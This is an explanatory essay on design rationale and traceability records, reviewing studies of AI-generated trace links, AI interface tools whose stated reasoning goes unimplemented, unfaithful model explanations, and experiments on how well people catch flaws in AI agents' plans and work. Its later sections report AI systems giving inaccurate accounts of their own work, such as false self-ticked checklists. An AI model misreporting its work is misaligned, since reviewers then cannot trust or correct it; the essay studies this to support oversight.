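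The readers were also in different positions. Designers in a meeting already share much of the background and are mostly trying to settle what to build, but an owner's engineer has to decide whether to agree with someone else's choices. Garcia and colleagues noticed this difference among their own readers. City inspectors only wanted to check values against the building code, while people who had to agree with a design also asked why the designer had chosen one option over another.

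People may also stop asking questions that nobody ever answers. In Kuffner and Ullman's study, the examiner volunteered helpful information to two of the three engineers before the main task. Those two later relied on the examiner 2.3 and 3.5 times as much as the third did. About 7% of the third engineer's questions and guesses were about purpose, compared with 11% and 24% for the others. With only three engineers, one of them working on a different design, this could easily be chance. If it isn't, studies of people who are used to poor documents will underestimate how much they would use good ones.

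Together, these studies suggest that most questions are about what the design is and how it works, and fewer are about the reasons for it. The questions about reasons may still matter more. One reviewer asked why a laboratory would have 15 air changes per hour when 12 was fairly normal, and whether anyone had calculated the figure. The answer could affect the size of the fans and ducts, and a reviewer can't get it from a drawing.

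These studies measured how people changed, reused or asked about a design. Neither they nor the surveys of confusion in code reviews counted the faults that reviewers found or missed.

### Who does the writing and who benefits

Engineers often leave these records unfinished. The most common explanation is that the person who writes down a reason is rarely the one who will need it. Buckingham Shum and colleagues take this point from Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups. They argue that no designer will reliably record good reasons for an unknown reader with an unknown task.

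In one project that Garcia and colleagues observed, an owner shelved plans for an office building and revived them five years later. The original designer had left the company, so a successor had to work out the ventilation system from the old documents. The original designer had little reason to explain the design for a successor, because designers at that early stage are usually competing for a contract, and any time they spend on explanations is wasted if they lose.

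Recording reasons also takes mental effort. In the underpass example, someone might say, "Let's have two pumps in case one breaks." To put this into QOC, the notation with questions, options and criteria, the team has to separate the proposal from the reason, decide which is the option and which the criterion, give each a short name and link them, all while the conversation continues.

Sutcliffe and Ryan watched about twelve software designers try QOC (Questions, Options, Criteria). After 20 minutes of training, the group had 15 minutes to use it on a safety device for a gas jet. Nearly a third of what they said (31%) was about the notation, such as whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Eight months later, none of the seven who replied had used QOC again. Five said they had no opportunity because they mostly extended existing software, and two thought it unsuitable.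 None expected to use it in future.

The test conditions weren't very favorable to the notation. The training was short, the notation was new to everyone, and the designers' managers had not encouraged them to use it afterwards. But most companies that introduce such a notation will probably face the same problems.

Designers leave some knowledge out of the record because they don't think to mention it. To calculate how much space the air ducts need, a ventilation designer has to decide how much air will flow and how fast. Garcia and colleagues found that designers generally didn't mention either figure, even though building codes limit both. Other reasons are lost because of where people come up with them. Kuffner and Ullman mention sketches on napkins and decisions on the shop floor, which seldom make it into a design notebook. They also mention notes that confuse even their author a few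 months later.

Fear of blame may also make records incomplete. Kuffner and Ullman point out that a design notebook can help defend a decision in a liability case. But it could also show that an engineer knew about a risk and accepted it, so a nervous engineer might prefer to leave doubts out. These studies don't show how common that is.

Some methods reduce the work of recording design rationale or give the people involved an immediate benefit. Buckingham Shum and colleagues have someone map the discussion on a screen during the meeting, so that participants can see their arguments laid out as they talk. They developed the software for this, so they are not neutral judges of it. Garcia and colleagues built a program that predicts the designer's choices from the requirements, building codes and physical laws. When the designer makes the predicted choice, the program can record the reasons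 behind its prediction, which leaves the designer less to write. A reviewer can check that justification, but it doesn't show how the designer reached the decision.

The uncertain benefit makes it harder to persuade anyone to spend time on these records. Burge's *Design rationale* (2008) surveyed more than 30 years of work and concluded that many, if not most, rationale projects had received little or no empirical evaluation. A manager who declines to spend engineers' time on such records may be making a mistake, but there is little research evidence to show it.

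### A company that manages without the links

Even good records go out of date. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes how researchers tried to use a large telecommunications company's records to find out why its heavy investment in testing didn't seem to produce matching quality. They needed to know which tests belonged to which requirements, but the company had no direct links between the two.

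The researchers therefore tried to connect requirements to tests indirectly. The company did link its requirements to issue reports, which describe defects. If the researchers could connect each report to the code change that fixed the defect, they could get from the change to the tests. The issue tracker had a field for this, but only about 10% of the reports used it. Next they searched the descriptions that programmers attach to code changes. The required template had a place for the issue number, yet the search found few matches. When the researchers read 50 descriptions at random, they found that most were filled in by automatic tools or written for code cleanup. They eventually had to give up on the study.

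Fucci and colleagues suggest some plausible causes, though they didn't investigate them. Different departments managed the requirements, code and tests, and kept them in separate tools that didn't work together. Links also become outdated through ordinary work. One team may change a shared component and update its own documents without knowing that another team's documents also refer to it. After many such changes, the links no longer match the software, and by then reconstructing them takes a lot of work.

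The company nevertheless had thousands of developers and millions of lines of code, and it apparently satisfied its customers. Its staff managed with links among requirements and from requirements to issue reports. Fucci and colleagues therefore suggest that the academic literature may have overstated the need for traceability.

They may be right about the people who build the software, who know whom to ask and which team owns what, but their argument is less convincing for reviewers. The researchers were competent outsiders with access to the requirements, code, test results and issue reports, and staff to help them. They still couldn't find out how well the company had tested each requirement. An independent reviewer would have been in the same position, probably with less time.

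### Records made to satisfy a rule

Regulators can refuse approval without these records, which gives companies a reason to produce them but not necessarily to make them useful. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, writes that projects rarely plan their trace links and often add them as an afterthought. He cites an analysis of the trace data that medical device manufacturers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. The manufacturers had all tried to follow the agency's guidelines, but almost all of their submissions had serious deficiencies. Links were missing or redundant, and some connected items at such an unsuitable level of detail that their purpose was very hard to determine.

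Those companies may have been trying their best, but an inquiry into the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, concluded that the people responsible had not taken the record seriously. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air duct.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case, an assurance case about safety, for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005, but it failed to identify this danger, as it should have. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems finished its share with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and 30% "unclassified",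 and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported signing it off.

A reviewer could have noticed those open hazards without knowing anything about fuel systems. Other signs take more work to find. If engineers used a safety case to look for dangers, it probably changed something, so a reviewer can ask which part, procedure or limit is different because of it. If nobody can name one, either the design was already excellent or the engineers weren't looking for dangers. Entries dated from when engineers were making decisions are also more convincing than a complete set dated the month before an audit.

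It also helps to ask who else uses the record. Testers relied on the A-7E aircraft's requirements document for years, so they had a reason to complain about mistakes in it. If the only reader is an auditor who checks that every box is filled, nobody has much reason to correct a wrong entry.

None of these signs proves the record is true. The engineers on Ariane 5 took their analysis seriously and were still wrong about the horizontal bias. The most direct check is to pick a few important entries and compare them with what they describe. On the Nimrod, that would have meant inspecting the aircraft itself to see what lay close to the hot duct.

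## Can AI systems write these records accurately?

AI systems can write trace links and reasons in minutes, which removes much of the work that leads engineers to leave them out. But the records AI systems wrote in studies from 2026 contained many errors. A reviewer can find many of these by comparing the record with the design. It is much harder to tell whether a stated reason affected the system's decision.

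### How a language model recovers trace links

Most research on AI and traceability tries to recover links that developers never recorded. In the usual method, a program first converts every requirement and code file into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each requirement, it picks the files with the closest numbers as candidates, so that a language model doesn't have to judge every possible pair. The model then reads the requirement with each candidate and decides whether to link them.

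Researchers compare the results with a list of correct links that people drew up, and calculate two fractions:

precision = correct links found ÷ all links found

recall = correct links found ÷ all correct links

In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of linking requirements to code with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. One test system was eTour, a tourism program with 116 code files. Its requirements are 58 use cases, which describe step by step what a user does with the program. Of the 6,728 possible pairs of a use case and a code file, 308 are correct links.

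For each use case, the program picked the 20 closest files as candidates for the model to judge, but 60 of the 308 correct links led to other files. On Dronology, a system for controlling drones, the candidates left out 217 of 393 correct links.

Newer models can read much more text at once, so Banerjee and colleagues also gave GPT-5 all the code together with one requirement at a time. They tried a cautious prompt and one that told the model to prefer false links to missing ones. They then added more agents, which were copies of the same model with different roles. These are the results for eTour:

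| Method | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick candidates, then judge each pair | 169 | 145 | 139 | 54% | 55% |
| One agent reads all the code, cautious prompt | 188 | 148 | 120 | 56% | 61% |
| One agent reads all the code, prefers false links | 269 | 872 | 39 | 24% | 87% |
| The same, then a critic objects and an author revises | 239 | 420 | 69 | 36% | 78% |
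| Two agents argue for and against links, a judge decides | 257 | 540 | 51 | 32% | 83% |

One use case, about a tourist submitting feedback on a site, has six correct links. With the cautious prompt, the single agent found four of them and added four false ones. It missed a file that contains none of the use case's main terms, and another in which only 30 of 281 lines deal with checking visits. Some of the "false" links may be reasonable, and the people who compiled the list of correct links may have left them out.

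### False links and missing links

A false link is much easier to correct than a missing one. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to read a use case and a file and decide whether they belong together. The single agent that erred toward false links rather than missing ones returned 1,141 links on eTour. Checking them all and removing the 872 false ones would take 38 hours. To find the 39 missing links, the reviewer would have to check the other 5,587 pairs, which would take another 186 hours.

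Hardly anyone will look for missing links, so they tend to stay missing. This matters most when an engineer uses the links to find out what a change affects. False links do the most harm when a reviewer relies on them, without checking them, to look for gaps such as the infusion pump's missing battery.

Researchers in this field usually care more about missing links, and combine the two fractions in a score that gives recall more weight:

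F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The debating agents had the best average F2 score over three systems, at 50% or 51% depending on the prompt. The single agent that preferred false links got 46%, and the method that picks candidates first got 42%. Debate also shortened the list of links to check, but sometimes it greatly reduced recall. On Dronology, it halved the list but cut recall from 70% to 50%. F2 suits an engineer who wants to know what a change might affect, but a reviewer looking for unaddressed requirements may prefer higher precision.

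### Prompts, pictures and untidy requirements

The wording of the question can greatly affect which links a model accepts. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) first asked a model whether a design element "fulfils" a requirement, and it accepted weak connections. One requirement called for making data available through a ring buffer, a block of memory that a program reuses from the start each time it reaches the end. The model linked this requirement to a passage on how to tell whether such a buffer is full or empty. Adding the word "directly" to the question raised precision from 38% to 49% and left recall unchanged. But a later prompt containing the same word made a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reject nearly every link.

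They then used the best prompt, with two worked examples, on several kinds of documents:

| What the model linked | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace requirements to design elements | 40% | 82% | 68% |
| Clinic use cases to test cases | 58% | 93% | 83% |
| Clinic use cases to interaction diagrams | 89% | 80% | 82% |
| Healthcare requirements to regulations | 41% | 84% | 69% |

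The models in this study date from 2024, but newer models aren't always better at the task. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the method that picks candidates first, GPT-5 proposed fewer links on eTour. Precision rose from 41% to 54%, but recall fell from 73% to 55%.

Industrial documents can be much harder than these public datasets. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) worked with a Japanese company whose requirements include figures, workflows and tables as images. In their test documents, 110 of the 171 correct links involved at least one image. A method that reads only text found 17 of the correct links. A version that also read images found 49, with 34% precision and 29% recall. It did worst on links from images to texts, where it found 7 of 60, mainly because it failed to pick the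 right texts as candidates.

The model also had to state its confidence in each link. Keeping only the links with a stated confidence of 100% removed 196 of 292 false links, but also 18 of 67 correct ones. Stated confidence was therefore useful for sorting links, but only about a third of the links with 100% confidence were correct. The company's documents could not leave its control, so the researchers used models small enough to run on a single processor. The best current models might do better.

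Part of the difficulty comes from how the requirements are written. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) tested five recovery methods on 189 use cases from eTour and the healthcare application iTrust. Thirteen of the 16 writing features it analysed had at least a weak effect on the results. Recovery was worse when several use cases each described part of one function, when steps were long, and when sentences contained negatives or pronouns that referred to earlier text.

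Some supposed defects in the requirements helped. Implementation details often share words with the code, which makes links easier to find, although guides to good requirements tell writers to leave such details out so that designers can choose their own solution. Precision was also about 20 percentage points higher for use cases with the most links (up to 12) than for those with the fewest. This may be partly because a guess is more likely to be right when more of the possible links are correct.

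Errors in the code's documentation can mislead a model too. Banerjee and colleagues found that one of eTour's comments, which were translated from Italian, now means the opposite of what was intended.

### Links that the compiler checks

Developers or AI systems could avoid much of this trouble by recording the links as they write code. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, proposes making the links part of the program. A tool reads the project's requirements and generates a small piece of code for each one, called a Traceable, which contains the requirement's title, status and version. Whoever implements the requirement refers to its Traceable in the code and in the tests.

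The infusion pump's dose counter code would refer to the Traceable for the hourly dose limit. If the maker withdrew that requirement, the tool would mark the Traceable as deprecated, and programmers would see a warning wherever the code used it. After a grace period, the tool would delete the Traceable, and the program would not compile until someone had dealt with every reference to it. The tool can also compare dates to find requirements that changed more recently than the code that refers to them.

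This prevents links to requirements that no longer exist, and it lets people and AI systems record links in the same way. But a compiler can't check whether the code meets the requirement, so a program with a false link would compile without a warning. Schlathölter illustrates the method with a generic example, which doesn't show how well it would work on a large project.

### Reasons that don't match the product

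AI systems also explain their designs, and the explanations can describe something the system didn't build. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 tasks to five tools that generate user interfaces from a written request: ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt. The tools produced 120 interfaces, each with an explanation. Eight tasks were mainly about organising information, eight about visual style and eight about functions, such as booking a table.

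The researchers took every statement from the explanations that was specific enough to check, such as a promise of tabs that work from the keyboard. They left out vague ones, such as a promise to make the design user-friendly. Two people independently compared each statement with the interface, then discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. The score for each interface was

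fidelity = (fully implemented statements + 0.5 × partly implemented statements) ÷ all statements

The mean was 0.75, so the researchers conclude that the tools failed to implement roughly 25% of their stated design reasoning. For functional tasks, the mean was 0.66, which raises the figure to 34%. Partly implemented statements count as half, so these percentages are not the share of statements that were entirely false. For example, a tool that fully implemented six of ten statements, partly implemented three and ignored one would score 0.75.

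Claude had the highest mean, 0.87, and Firebase Studio the lowest, 0.53. Vercel v0 scored 0.83 on both information and style but only 0.56 on functions, where its results varied a lot from task to task.

Functional failures are also the hardest to notice. A reviewer can see whether a page has three columns, but has to make a mistake on a form to find out whether it helps users recover from one.

Some of these statements were plans that the tool wrote before generating the interface. It may have departed from the plan without correcting the text, as human designers often do. The score measures the size of the mismatch, whatever its cause. The researchers also collected only one interface per tool and task, and another attempt might have turned out differently.

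An accurate explanation can still leave out what a reviewer most needs to know. Each request also implied two principles of good interface design, such as preventing errors or showing users what the system is doing, which the tool had to recognise for itself. Claude's explanations matched its interfaces best, but it implemented only 26 of the 48 principles, and only 1 of the 16 in the functional tasks. ChatGPT's explanations were somewhat less accurate, scoring 0.80, but it implemented 35 of the 48. A reviewer who only compared Claude's statements with its interfaces could have found most of the statements true and still approved forms that handled errors badly.

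The ban on outside code libraries in this experiment may have made the functional principles harder to implement. It doesn't excuse the mismatches, because the tools themselves selected what the code was supposed to do.

### Instructions written for AI agents

Coding agents start each session with no memory of a project, so developers keep instruction files for them that describe the code and set rules for changing it. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared 3,602 of these files, from 3,346 open-source projects, with the code they describe.

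The files were mostly right about where things are. The researchers estimate that 2.2% of the 41,090 statements that named a file or folder were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the README files that developers write for people. When a later code change made a statement wrong, someone corrected or removed it in 61% of cases, usually as part of the same change.

The rules were less accurate. The researchers could check 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. In 26 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One file forbids business code from using a library that it already used in 107 places.

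Many of these rules seem to describe the architecture the team wanted. A few files make this clear, for example by mentioning that the team is removing a library, but most don't. A reviewer who read such a rule as a description of the program would misunderstand how its parts depend on each other. Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The rules often lack reasons too. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular projects in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason.

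These findings are only indirect evidence about AI-written records, because people may well have written most of the records studied. Only about 25% of the files were first added in a change with a visible sign of help from an AI agent, and 24 of the 33 broken rules came from changes without such a sign. The share of paths that the researchers' program couldn't find was about the same in files with a sign of AI help (4.9%) as in the others (5.5%).

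### Reasons that don't match the decision

A reviewer can find a missing link or a false statement about an interface by looking at the product. But a stated reason can fit the product and still have nothing to do with why the AI system made the decision. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. A reviewer usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful.

Suppose an AI planner recommends two 50-litre pumps for the underpass and explains that if one failed, the other could keep the road open in an ordinary storm. The argument is sound, but the planner may have chosen them because the request mentioned a supplier that sells 50-litre pumps. The plan and the stated reason would be the same in both cases.

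Imteyaz and colleagues tested explanations only against the product, but one of their results shows how this could happen. Given the same request, the five tools produced interfaces that were fairly similar in appearance and layout, yet their explanations presented the designs as tailored to the users in the request. A tool may have used a standard layout and then composed reasons for it. But the layout may also have suited those users, and the researchers had no human designs to compare the interfaces with.

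Experimenters can detect some unfaithful explanations because they control what the model receives. Imteyaz and colleagues cite two such studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added features to their prompts that biased the models' answers, and the models' explanations didn't account for the change. Lanham and colleagues altered early steps in a model's written reasoning and found that the final answer could stay the same, which suggests the answer didn't depend on those steps.

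A reviewer who can run the planner could try something similar: delete the supplier's name from the request and see whether the planner still recommends two pumps. If the recommendation changes, the explanation left out something important. If it stays the same, the supplier's name probably wasn't the cause, but something else in the request could have been. A reviewer who has only the review package can't run this test.

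Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for such a test, since the answer may not depend on that reasoning. People who assess a model's explanation can judge whether it fits the documents, but they can't see whether it produced the answer. This limit applies to the industrial case study in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026), where two models found and explained trace links and people assessed the explanations.

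### Approving a plan and trusting the planner

To approve a plan, a reviewer mainly needs the stated reasons to match it and be sound, as with a human team's justification. That is not enough when the planner may have selected which evidence to present, as with the five rain gauges.

An AI system can make this kind of checking much quicker without explaining how it reached its answer. Ghimire and Damian used Claude to help look for code that broke the rules, and asked it to give the file and line for each result. Human reviewers could then read that line instead of searching the whole program.

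The real cause of a planner's decisions matters when people rely on decisions that nobody has checked. Suppose the planner designs 50 pumping stations, and a reviewer has time to check only five and finds them all sound. If the planner really chooses pumps so that one alone can keep the road open, the other 45 stations are probably sound too. If it bases its choice on whichever supplier the request mentions, it may put two 50-litre-per-second pumps where ordinary storms bring 80 litres per second, and still say that one pump can keep the road open.

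## Do people find the flaws in AI plans when requirements and assumptions are written out?

In the most direct test so far, people found no more of an AI agent's mistakes when a display listed requirements and assumptions, though they were more confident in their verdicts and slightly faster at checking the work. Some other displays have done better, mainly when they led people to compare two sources of information.

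Most of these experiments concern work that an agent has already finished. Finding flaws in a plan could well be harder, because there are no results to check yet.

### The ordinary list of steps

The direct test of this question is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had used AI agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks with a web browser, files and code. It normally shows its work as a long list of planned steps, a description of each action, short summaries and screenshots.

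In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, made six times, was to estimate the price for a child when the agent couldn't find it. Only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two people noticed.

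Participants found the list long and repetitive, and several of them mainly checked the final answer.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short text explaining the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots
- a specification, with a checklist of requirements for the answer and a list of the assumptions the agent had made

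For the aquarium task, one listed assumption might be that the family doesn't want guest passes. The full list of steps was still available beside each summary.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

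The specification looks best, but its tasks may have been easier, since each display had its own three tasks. The difference between 39% and 65% is also only six verdicts out of 23. People spent longest on the specification, partly because they kept going back to the full list to find out what the agent had done.

### Requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence

The third study compared an improved specification with the ordinary list. The new display kept the list and screenshots and added the requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the evidence and highlighted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong.

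The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which compares the difference between two averages with how much individual results vary:

g ≈ (average with the new display − average with the ordinary list) ÷ standard deviation

People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the list. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so people were faster with the new display by about 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

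| Measure | Ordinary list | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study doesn't rule out that the display affects accuracy. The interval for time includes zero, so the faster checking could be due to chance. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

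The counts are less encouraging than the percentages. Participants gave 48 verdicts with each display, and 35 were correct with the ordinary list and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers more often with the new one.

The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, but the evidence for it is also weak. It comes from comparing 11 missed errors with 11 others on different tasks, and one person could account for several of them.

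The green ticks may explain part of this. The researchers based each tick on the agent's own account of whether it had met the requirement, even when that account was false. An AI planner that filled in its own checklist could easily produce the same false ticks. Participants could also redo the task themselves on the web, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

### Letting people edit the plan

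Another idea is that people will judge a plan more accurately if they help to make it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it carried the plan out, some could do both and some neither. All of them reported whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

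Between 75% and 97% of people in each group gave the right answer on the good plans, but only 3% to 27% did on the flawed ones. Most people trusted the plans, whether good or flawed, and being able to edit them didn't make that trust more accurate. Editing also made the good plans slightly worse. The researchers had rated them 5 out of 5, and after editing their average ratings were between 4.3 and 4.8.

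One of the flawed plans was for exchanging currency. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial. The agent completed the task correctly in 10% to 13% of cases when participants could edit the plan, and never when they couldn't.

Some of the trust was less misplaced than the figures suggest. In the experiment by He and colleagues, trust counted as wrong whenever a plan had less than the top rating, but the agent still completed one of the flawed plans, for paying off a credit card, in 78% of the fully automatic runs. The currency plan is a clearer failure because most people trusted it even though it couldn't work as written. None of the plans had a separate list of assumptions, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped.

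### What an approval means

In a deployed system called HULA, software engineers have to approve a plan for changing the code before the AI carries it out. They approved 82% of the plans that the system successfully generated, according to Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*.

No one can tell from the approval rate how closely the engineers read the plans. Suppose they received 100 plans and approved 82. If 80 of the plans were sound, careful engineers might have approved all 80 and only 2 flawed ones. If only 60 were sound, engineers who barely looked might have approved 50 sound plans and 32 flawed ones. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which plans were flawed and count how many of those the engineers approved.

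Felder and colleagues suggest treating a plan as something to authorise. A reviewer who accepts it gives the agent permission to do a particular piece of work, but doesn't certify that the plan is right. The accepted plan then becomes a record of what the reviewer allowed, and someone can compare it with the finished work.

People often give this permission lightly. Five of the 10 software practitioners the researchers interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the result later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

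The researchers built Waypoint to make these reviews more useful. Its plans list what the agent couldn't inspect, the evidence for each assumption, the options the agent rejected and how it will test each phase. Reviewers can comment on any of these directly. Sixteen developers used Waypoint to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager, and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to plan another.

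With Waypoint, the developers made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 requests to correct or add required behaviour, compared with 7. They made fewer requests about how the plan was presented (7 compared with 12). Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 in the ordinary mode.

They were also more willing to let the agent proceed, rating this 3.9 out of 5 with Waypoint and 3.4 without it. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. This could be another case of confidence rising without understanding, though the quiz had only three questions and nobody had seen the code before. The extra confidence may also have been partly justified, because when agents later carried out the plans, they followed 31 of the 33 reviewer requests that the researchers could trace in the Waypoint plans,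 compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans.

The experiment doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people find flaws, because the researchers didn't plant any. All 32 finished implementations passed the researchers' tests of required behaviour, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

In the study of the three shorter displays, half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This is probably the main reason well-presented plans get past reviewers.

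A sensible process makes a correct result more likely, but it is weak evidence that each step was done correctly. An agent can visit the aquarium's website, look up the prices and do the arithmetic correctly, and still get the wrong answer because one of the prices was a guess. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which showed the order of the steps most clearly.

Written requirements can reassure people in the same way. One participant in the third study judged an answer correct because the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. That suggests the agent understood the task, but it doesn't show that it met the requirements.

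Passing tests can have this effect too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the available tests. Participants could reread all the requirements at any time, and the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

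The researchers also worked out how far people got with each defect:

| What participants did | Hidden defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways, one of them by reading the code.

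The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The written requirement helped only if someone turned it into a test like that.

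Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. A requirement's usefulness to a reviewer therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer knows how to test it.

### What developers do now

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When they review the agent's code, 63% compare it with the requirements and 38% rely on automated tests. About half (51%) find it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 69% agree that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

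People who review code carefully may not be as careful when an agent asks for permission to take an action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file. Of the developers who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look. The figure is 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and nearly two thirds lived in the United States, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general. The 63% may also include both developers who write a test for each requirement and developers who read the requirement and the code and decide that they seem to match.

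### Records that led to real checks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a graph in *From Review to Reuse*. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns an agent's finished work into a graph in which each box is an operation and the lines show where its data went. Users can open a box to see its exact inputs and outputs. Twenty people judged whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it.

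The graph helped most when the mistake was visible in its structure. In one task, the user's request mixed up which news articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed this with the graph, compared with one of six without it. The graph helped less when the agent got a fact wrong. When the agent accepted a fictional place on a job applicant's CV as a location in Europe, three of six people noticed with the graph, compared with two of six without it.

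This result does not necessarily contradict the poor result for the flowchart, because the flowchart summarised the agent's main actions, while the graph let people inspect the data at every step.

How people checked also mattered, with or without the graph. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 11 of 13 sessions with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Those who looked at both the graph and the output but didn't compare them were right in 4 of 8 sessions. Without the graph, those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. People chose how to check, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with.

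A bigger problem with the result is that every task in the experiment contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The graph may have made people better at telling good work from bad, or it may only have made them more suspicious.

Assumptions seem most useful when they remind the reader of another option. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study liked being told that the agent had picked the most common breed of dog when others were possible. That gives the reader a specific choice to disagree with. One participant in the second study preferred the specification because, unlike the other two summaries, it showed what the agent seemed unable to find.

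Visible problems may make people check more carefully, at least for a while. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests. When a task with correct code came between the failed task and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a plan that marks one requirement as unmet may get a closer reading than a plan that marks them all as met.

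### Separating the record from its presentation

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues introduced the requirements and assumptions at the same time as the ticks, highlights and links. Felder and colleagues changed both how the agent wrote its plans and how developers read them. Neither experiment therefore separates the effect of the record's content from the effect of its presentation.

To separate them, researchers could prepare the same set of plans in four versions:

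| | Plain text | Highlights and links |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | version 1 | version 2 |
| Steps, requirements and assumptions | version 3 | version 4 |

Each reviewer would get one version at random. If the record helps, people should find more flaws when the requirements and assumptions are included, even in plain text. If the presentation helps, they should find more flaws with highlights and links, even when the plan lists only steps. The green ticks need a separate test, with some of them deliberately wrong, because they present a conclusion to the reader.

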